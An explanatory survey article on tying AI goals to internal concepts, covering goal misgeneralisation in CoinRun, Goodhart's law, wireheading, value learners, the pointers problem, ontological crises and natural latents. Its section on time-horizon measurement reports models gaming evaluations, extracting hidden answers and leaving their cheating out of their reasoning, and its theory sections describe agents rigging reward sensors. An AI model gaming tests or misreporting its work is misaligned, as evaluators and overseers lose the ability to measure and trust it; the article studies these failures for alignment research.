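# Grounding AI goals in interpretable internal concepts: existing proposals, results and failures

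## Goals, proxies and internal concepts

Developers rarely write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They choose a number they can compute, such as a rating from human judges or the share of software tests that pass, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise it. The number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a system can raise it without doing what they want. One family of proposals tries to address this problem by using the system's internal concepts. Neural networks appear to represent some things that people can name, for instance that a sentence is true or that a person is in pain. If researchers could locate such a representation, they might be able to tie the system's goal to it and rely less on an outside score.

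### What training rewards

Developers train networks on behaviour in two main ways. In imitation learning, they supply examples, such as human-written text, and the algorithm changes the network so that its outputs more closely match them. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a reward function scores the result, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

The reward can come from a fixed rule, such as ten points for a coin in a game. For tasks that no rule captures, developers use a reward model, a second network that scores outputs. People compare many pairs of answers and mark the better one in each, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers that no person has seen. The language model then samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting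 too far from a reference copy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

None of this checks why the system produced a high-scoring output, so two things can go wrong. The reward may be a poor proxy, and the system scores well while doing something nobody wanted. Or the reward may be exactly right, but the system still learns to pursue something that only correlated with it during training.

### An agent that ran past the coin

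The standard demonstration that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

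In the test, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skill but earns little of the training reward $R$, and acts as though it were maximising a different reward $R'$. Here $R$ is "get the coin" and $R'$ is "move right". The two agree on every training level, so the training reward did not distinguish between them.

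*CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun, suggests that the coin mattered little to the trained agent. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The remedy in this case is a small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The amount of variety needed differs from task to task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept using location as its cue until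 the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Both groups also knew which coincidence to break, but nobody has a list of the coincidences for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

The same paper also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it, but in all 114 trials the actor passed through and kept moving right. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Someone searching this network for its goal would have found these two candidates, neither of them the coin, and the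 one that looked more like a value did not govern the agent's behavior.

### Goodhart's law

Unlike CoinRun, most real tasks lack a correct reward, and the resulting problems get worse with optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or search pushes towards a higher score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

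*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a system has three possible answers to a question. Each answer has a true acceptability $q$ and a score $s$ on an irrelevant feature that the reward model has wrongly learned to reward. The reward is $r = 0.6q + 0.4s$.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability $q$ | Irrelevant score $s$ | Reward $r$ |
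|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On ordinary outputs the reward looks fine, since it ranks answer 1 above answer 2 and answer 3 rarely appears. But answer 3, the worst answer, has the highest reward. Suppose the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With one draw, average acceptability is 0.74. With four draws it rises to 0.84, because answer 1 is usually chosen over answer 2. With sixteen it falls to 0.76, and with a hundred it is 0.47, because answer 3 appears in 87% of batches and is chosen whenever it appears. The average reward rises throughout. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar reversal in experiments, where optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance on the stronger "gold"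 reward model used as the standard.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether optimising a measure $M$ eventually lowers the goal $G$ depends on the discrepancy $\xi$ between them, and in particular on how often $\xi$ takes extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out the cases. If extreme values are more common in $G$ than in $\xi$, a very high score mostly reflects a high $G$, and optimisation stays useful. As the tail of $\xi$ gets heavier relative to that of $G$, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top-scoring candidates shrinks towards zero, and further optimisation becomes useless (the weak form of the law). In the strong form, the correlation turns negative, and the expected goal $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M \geq t]$ falls as the threshold $t$ rises. In practice, developers seldom know the tail of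 $\xi$, because it depends on rare outputs, which are the least likely to appear among the examples that people judged.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, which David Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished earlier. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates only imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds, which is roughly what happens with answer 3. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of answer length: informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to score answers by their length, and selecting on that score then yields longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart,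 the system actively manipulates the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their results to cover this case, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the trends they had measured might not hold for stronger models.

### A measurement that depends on how one scores cheating

By 2026 models were strong enough to make this a practical nuisance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, reports a measure called a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating this duration to the model's chance of success, and finds the duration at which that chance is 50%.

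In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. If METR counted such attempts as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon came to about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted them as successes, the figure went beyond 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR states that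 it changed no conclusions as a result.)

Other evaluators have seen much the same behaviour, so it is not limited to one model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still searched for it, in the project's history or elsewhere on the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. If so, the parallel with CoinRun is close, because finding the answer and working it out earned the same reward in training, and the habit persisted after the conditions that rewarded it were gone. However, this is Gui's interpretation, and the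 behaviour of trained models cannot establish what happened during training.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In a test of whether a model would let itself be interrupted, models scored well on safety because they had misunderstood the environment. Asking a model what it did is unreliable too. AISI found that models did not reliably acknowledge their cheating and often left it out of their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working.

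### What there is to read inside a network

If behaviour and self-report don't settle what a network's goal is, the other place to look is its internal workings. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. When a language model processes "The capital of France is", it computes a list for each piece of the text at every layer, often with thousands of entries. A single entry usually means little on its own.

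A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. For example, if the activations shift in the same direction whenever the text is in French, whether it is a recipe or a contract, that direction is a feature for French. The dot product $h \cdot v$ of the activations $h$ and the direction $v$ gives the strength of the feature on a given input.

Researchers look for a concept chosen in advance by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. For truth, they might run a thousand true and a thousand false statements through the model, record the activations $h$, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe then works on new statements, the activations carry information that separates true from false, but this doesn't show that the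 network uses that information.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns features without a researcher specifying the concepts in advance. It approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large set, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the directions it has learned and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. On a sentence about a bridge in fog, a few dozen features out of tens of thousands might be active. A researcher then looks at which other texts activate each of these features, and labels one "bridges" and another "weather" if its texts share that topic.

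A world model is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will follow. In a chess program, it stores the position on the board and computes the position after each move. Some world models also contain latent variables, which are quantities the system infers but never observes. For example, a medical model might infer an infection from a patient's temperature and blood counts. Much of what people care about must also be inferred, so some proposals attach goals to latent variables rather than to sensor readings.

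Reward models are also neural networks with their own activations and features. A reward model that scores answers by their length has learned to rely on the wrong feature.

### Four steps

Grounding a system's goal in an internal concept requires four steps. CoinRun is a simple environment, but it illustrates what each step involves.

1. Say which concept is meant. "The agent touches the coin" is easy enough. "This person is well" is not, since someone has to specify what in the system's model counts as the person and what counts as being well, a difficulty known as the pointers problem.
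2. Find the concept in the system. A probe for "coin" fitted only on the original training levels might really detect the end wall, because the two always appeared together. The ambiguity that misled the agent can mislead the researcher as well.
3. Connect the concept to what the system pursues. Suppose the CoinRun network did contain a clean coin feature. Finding it would change nothing, and the agent would go on running to the right until someone made its choices depend on that feature.
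4. Keep the connection sound under optimisation. Once training pushes up an internal reading, that reading is a measure that has become a target, and the network may learn to produce a high reading with no coin in sight. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train on internal readings at all.

The proposals differ mainly in the third step. Some have a planner maximise a quantity defined over the variables of a world model. Others use a probe's reading as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. A third approach waits until a system has learned a good range of concepts, then picks one as its goal. A fourth edits concepts during training to influence which ones the network comes to rely on. The choice also affects how hard the last step is, because a reward computed from a probe puts optimisation pressure on that probe at every update, whereas a one-off edit to a finished network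 does not.

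## Defining a goal over the contents of a world model

A planning agent needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action and a score for ranking those outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score is the reward the agent expects to receive. The oldest proposal for grounding a goal instead computes the score directly from the predicted state of the world, so the score doesn't depend on a sensor's reading or a judge's rating.

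Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write both objectives in the same notation. Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probability, by the agent's own model, that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $P(r \mid s)$ the probability that it then observes reward $r$. A reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest $V_{\text{RL}}$, and a "utility agent" the action with the highest $V_u$:

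$$V_{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} P(s \mid a)\,P(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Their example is a chess agent that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable agent will try to win. A much more capable one might notice that it can alter its reward sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board, which scores highly under $V_{\text{RL}}$. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. The utility agent gains nothing from altering the sensor, because the reward $r$ does not appear in $V_u$.

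Someone has to write $u$, though, and its input is the agent's own representation of states. A designer can read the board position from a chess program's representation, but usually nobody can read a neural network's representation this way. Even if they could, a goal like "make people happy" would be hard to write down.

### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) tries to spare designers from writing $u$. They supply a pool of candidate utility functions $U$ and a rule for what counts as evidence for each, and the agent works out the rest as it goes. With $h_{<k}$ for everything the agent has done and observed before step $k$, and $h$ for a complete history up to its planning horizon, it chooses

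$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

The outer sum weights each possible future by its probability. The inner sum scores that future by averaging the candidates, each weighted by its probability given the evidence available in that future.

*Value learners & wireheading* motivates the rule with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.7 to "the customer wants it at home" and 0.3 to "at work", and a correct delivery scores 1. Flying straight to the customer's home has an expected score of 0.7. If the drone can phone first, the delay subtracts 0.1, but it will hear "home" in 70% of futures and "work" in 30%, and deliver correctly either way, for a score of 0.9. The agent therefore has a reason to find out what people want, which it would not have with a fixed utility function.

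The weak point is $P(U \mid h)$, because the agent's own actions help determine $h$. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent with two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The true one, $u_1$, has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to a loss. The other, $u_2$, has probability 1/3 and assigns +1 to a loss. Losing on purpose therefore has an expected utility of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But if the agent loses and also rigs its sensor to read 1, the probability of $u_2$ rises to 1, because only $u_2$ is consistent with a reward of 1 for a loss. The plan then scores 1 on the basis of evidence the agent manufactured.

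One can fairly blame this problem on a badly chosen $P(U \mid h)$ rather than on Dewey's formula, because a better evidence rule would ignore a reading from a rigged sensor. But the formula leaves that choice to the designers, and to choose well they would need to recognise tampering in a state representation they may be unable to read.

Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem by comparing two predictions of the reward, one from the agent's ordinary forecast of its sensors and one from its beliefs about the utility functions. The agent may take only actions for which the two agree. After the rigged loss, the sensor forecast gives a reward of 1 with certainty, while the beliefs about utility give it a probability of 1/3, so the action is forbidden. For the permitted actions, the value reduces to $\sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$, where $C(u)$ is the agent's current probability for $u$,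 and the agent gains nothing by tampering. In a toy test with 20 states, a reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. How to build an agent that satisfies this assumption remained an open question.

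*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the general condition. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the reward function it learns depends only on the environment, not on the agent's actions. A weaker condition, "unriggable", still allows some undesirable manipulation. The paper also gives a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

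Dewey's candidate utility functions score a history of actions and observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines the goal over the internal states of a model that the agent learns. Hibbard was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent pick any function $d$ and observe $d(o)$ in place of the true observation $o$. They argued that an agent would use the box if its goal were to maximise reward, reach a target observation or predict the next observation.

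Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It first finds the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$, with a prior $\rho(q)$ that favours short programs:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

It then takes $q_0 = \lambda(h)$ as its world model and averages over the internal state histories $z$ that could lie behind what it has seen:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

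He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief rather than from anything he currently sees or hears.

One of his two worked examples shows why such an agent does not turn on the box. The environment contains a true-or-false variable $s$, which the agent observes directly while the box is off. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new random value, and the agent earns 1 at each step where its previous action matched $s$. An agent that observes $s$ matches it on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With the box on, the agent could make its observations show a match at every step, but the utility depends on $s$ in the model, and the model predicts that the agent would lose track of $s$ and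 its average would fall to 0.5.

This protection depends on the agent needing its observations. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, and so has no reason of this kind to keep its sensors accurate. That would be harmless if the model really were accurate, but Hibbard concedes in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that a learned model is always an approximation and that its errors become errors in the utility function.

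The example also depends on the agent having learned that $s$ differs from its observation of $s$. It can learn this by overriding the observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. An agent that never tried this might use one variable for both, and a utility function over that variable would be defined over its sensor. This would be the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, but in the world model.

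Hibbard also proved that the agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. The agent judges any rewrite by its current utility function, so a new goal never counts as an improvement. The result on self-deception rests on two examples, and Hibbard lists the lack of a general proof as a limitation.

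Designers still need a way to write $u_{q_0}$ before $q_0$ exists. For chess, they know the whole environment and can write the utility over its states from the start. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests that they supply specifications, such as text, images or recordings, and that an algorithm match these to structures in the learned model. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" requires the agent to find John Smith in its model and then his health. Hibbard assumes that such algorithms exist. In his examples, a short description matches exactly one Boolean variable. In general, the description might match nothing, or several things, and then the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match.

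### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about this matching step, and about why it is harder than it looks when the goal comes from a person. To keep human irrationality out of the way, Wentworth treats the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model over variables $X$, who picks the action $x_a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(X) \mid do(X_a = x_a)\,\right]$$

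where $do$ means that the person sets the action variable directly. The trouble comes from the inputs to $u$.

Most of the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent, meaning that people infer them from light and sound. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

People also care about the actual values of these variables rather than their own estimates of them. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out. Wentworth later gave the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system. If the engravers left a customer's name off, the customer would never know but would still have wanted it there.

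Many of the variables never appear in anyone's calculations. If $u(X) = \sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the person deciding only needs to compare values of $f(X_3)$. So someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about.

And some of the variables may match nothing at all. A person can want ghosts to be happy, and there are probably no ghosts.

An AI that tries to help such a person could plan with the person's model, but it would then inherit the person's mistakes about how the world works. It could instead plan with its own, better model, but the inputs to $u$ may not exist in that model. The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

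A person's behaviour doesn't reveal whether they care about latent variables or only about observations. In a reply to a commenter, Wentworth showed that averaging out the latent variables gives a new utility function over observations $o$ and actions $a$ alone, $u'(o, a) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid o, a]$, which yields exactly the same behaviour. For example, a person who wants their friends to be happy would make the same choices as one who wants only to receive signs of that happiness, weighted by how strongly each sign indicates it.

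### A lake and two plans

Suppose an AI manages a lake for an owner who wants healthy fish and checks on them by looking at photographs. Plan A replants the reed beds. It gives good photographs and healthy fish, each with probability 0.90. Plan B clears the water with a chemical that harms fish. It gives good photographs with probability 0.99 and healthy fish with probability 0.20.

Suppose also that the owner doesn't know which plan the AI followed. She is 95% confident that the fish are well if she sees good photographs, and 10% confident if she sees bad ones. Her expected confidence is then $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.865$ under plan A and $0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.10 \approx 0.942$ under plan B.

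| What the AI maximises | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |
| The owner's confidence that the fish are well | 0.865 | 0.942 | B |
| Healthy fish | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |

The owner's confidence is about the fish, but she has only the photographs to go on, so maximising her confidence still leads to the plan that harms most of the fish. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give lower rankings to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news.

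Suppose a value learner of Dewey's kind gives probability $p$ to "photographs are what matters" and $1 - p$ to "fish are what matters". Plan A scores 0.90 whatever $p$ is, and plan B scores $0.99p + 0.20(1 - p) = 0.20 + 0.79p$. Plan B wins only if $p$ exceeds $0.70/0.79$, or about 0.89, so an agent that wrongly favors photographs can still choose the reed beds. That safety margin disappears if the agent can influence $p$. If plan B includes a step that gets the owner to grade only photographs, and the agent's evidence rule treats those grades as a sign that photographs are what matters, then $p$ approaches 1 and plan B scores close to 0.99.

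Another remedy, which Wentworth considers, is to tell the owner the plans and let her rank them. This depends on her being able to predict what each plan would do. If she has never heard of the chemical, she will predict the results of plan B using a model that does not contain it.

The "healthy fish" row assumes that the pointers problem has a solution. The AI's model may have variables for dissolved oxygen, parasite counts and total fish mass, but none for what the owner means by a healthy fish. If someone defines the goal as total fish mass, a lake packed with overfed, diseased carp could get a high score, even though the goal is grounded in an internal concept.

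### When the model itself changes

The same gap can arise within a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asked what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the model its designers used to define that goal. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by how atoms move. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world.

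He proposes to translate states and keep the goal unchanged. If $U$ scores the states of the old model $O_0$, and a stochastic map $\phi$ sends each state of the new model $O_1$ to a probability distribution over old states, then $U \circ \phi$ scores the new states.

To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks only at how the two models behave. Each has a finite set of hidden states, a matrix $T^x$ with the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ with the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. He adds a second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, from old states to new. Good maps let either model stand in for the other. To predict what "move right" does in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, move right there, and translate back. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings.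 So the algorithm searches for the maps that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

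His test case is a corridor. The agent believes it has four squares, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this map:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
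|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, which is what most people would expect.

With other goals, the same map may not give the designers what they wanted. Suppose they had wanted the agent on the third square from the left. Under the map, new square 4 scores 1 and new square 3 scores 0.496, so the agent goes and stands on the fourth square. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same place, and the map preserves only the second description. The designers may have meant the first. The transition and sensor matrices don't include the designers' reasons for choosing that square, so no criterion built from those matrices alone could take those reasons into account.

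De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The search got stuck in several local optima even on a corridor of five squares. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when states are continuous. He also asks whether to keep distinguishing between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state one is in.

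A review posted under *The Pointers Problem* notes that Wentworth's question is very close to de Blanc's, except that the translation is from a person's model to an AI's rather than from an agent's old model to its new one. The reviewer's main criticism is that people's world models change as they learn. The review proposes starting from a deliberately loose model in which the goal makes sense, and admitting only detailed hypotheses about the world that come with a map $\iota$ back to that model. The reward in each hypothesis is then $r \circ \iota$, which has the same form as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, but the map comes with the hypothesis, so nobody has to find it after an ontological crisis. However, the loose model never changes, so the designers must get it right at the start.

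### Replies to Wentworth

Several commenters doubted that there was a problem. Some held that people care only about their estimates, and that this is why deception can make them content. Wentworth's plaque example suggests otherwise, though his own argument implies that behaviour alone could not show which view is right.

Others saw no harm in an AI sharing a person's mistaken beliefs, such as a belief in ghosts, because it would only waste some effort on them, much as the person does. One reply was to imagine a society whose whole morality rests on keeping its ancestors' spirits happy. What the AI did after finding no spirits would then matter a great deal. The same problem could arise with more ordinary things, since a sufficiently fine-grained physical model might have no variable for happiness or for tables.

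A further objection was that people have no single set of values to point at, because one can model the same person at many levels and infer different goals at each. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose utility function he has hard-coded. One could ascribe other goals to its circuits or subroutines, but "the utility function I hard-coded" still refers to one definite thing. This answers the point about levels of description, though it is less convincing for people, since nobody wrote their values down in one place.

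In the longest exchange, one commenter argued that an advanced AI will know what people mean by their words, so the matching variables will exist in its world model and an English sentence will pick them out. The commenter saw the remaining difficulty as making the AI care, and called this the motivation problem. An alien could come to understand human happiness perfectly through conversation and still be indifferent to it. Wentworth answered that developers also have to know which variables are the right ones, or have some other way to refer to them in a training signal. If a developer trains an AI to maximise presses of a button, and promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may know exactly what the developer has in mind and still hand over a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the press.

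A later commenter thought that language models had more or less solved the problem, since a person can ask one to pass the butter and it will know which butter. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of Wentworth's worry, in which nothing in the AI's model corresponds to anything people care about. But it does little to address the button example. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably have explained what METR's tests were for, yet it took the expected answers from hidden source code in them. Wentworth accepted that part of the motivation problem the commenter described is separate from the pointers problem. Solving the pointers problem would produce a usable specification of what someone means, and getting a system to pursue it, for instance by retargeting, would be further work.

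Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the problem's name, agreed with the diagnosis but did not want a general procedure for matching one model to another. He argued that people have preferences about how their values should carry over to a new picture of the world, and that an AI should learn how they would endorse doing it. He wanted the AI to adopt people's prior beliefs as well as their utility function, in the form they would accept on reflection. Otherwise an AI could have a perfect copy of someone's goals but believe that the moon is made of blue cheese, and so make plans that this person had good reason to distrust. The third square of de Blanc's corridor seems to support him, since only the designers' wishes can determine where the agent should stand. Wentworth granted that the best solution would need something of the kind. But he still expected a general method to find most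 correspondences and to report an error where none exists, because he thinks that different learners tend to settle on the same summaries of the world, an idea he later developed as natural latents.

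## Whether AI systems and people form the same concepts

If Wentworth is right that very different learners settle on much the same concepts, the system probably already has the concept a developer wants, and the developer needs to find it. Otherwise, a probe for "this person is well" might pick out a variable that matches the human concept on every example anyone checked but differs from it in later cases.

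The idea is known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the information about a system that matters far away from it usually has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on anything outside the container. The hypothesis adds that these summaries are the high-level concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. Proposals for grounding goals also need a further claim about values, so there are three claims to keep apart:

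1. The world contains concepts that many different learners converge on.
2. Ordinary human concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", are among them.
3. Human values are made of such concepts.

Evidence that two networks share concepts with each other is only weak evidence that they share them with people, because the networks could share concepts that no person has. Similarly, a network could share our concept of a chair without sharing our concept of a good life, so evidence for the first is only weak evidence for the second.

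### Natural latents

Two agents can make the same predictions using very different internal models. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when Alice can be certain that a latent variable in her model is a function of the latent variables in Bob's, whatever Bob's are.

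Their answer uses two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over these parts if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \qquad\text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives any more information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, since $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In practice both conditions hold only approximately, with a small error $\epsilon$. For example, two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have nearly the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about the molecules in the other.

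A biased coin illustrates the approximation. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone who doesn't know this flips it 1,000 times and splits the results into two halves of 500. Seeing about 300 heads in the first half makes about 300 in the second much more likely, but only because both halves reflect the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias mediates. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 500} \approx 0.022$, so the two estimates might be 0.61 and 0.59. The bias is therefore redundant to within about 0.02. The result of the 17th flip meets neither condition, because it can't be recovered from the second half and doesn't explain why the halves are similar.

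Whether redundancy holds depends on the choice of parts. If each flip were a part, redundancy would fail, because one flip gives very little information about the bias. The same problem arises with "dog" in an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. Dogs usually have four legs, but any given dog might have three, so nobody could recover the general facts about dogs from one animal. The post therefore uses large random sets of dogs as the parts, with perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each.

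Wentworth and Lorell calculate the exact error for a coarser quantity than the bias. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half.

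The theorem on translation follows from the two conditions. Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same parts. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent, they have that information in common. Everything they have in common passes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself, so a guarantee that holds for every choice requires each part alone to determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. When the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. For Carol's coin, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the winning side, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits.

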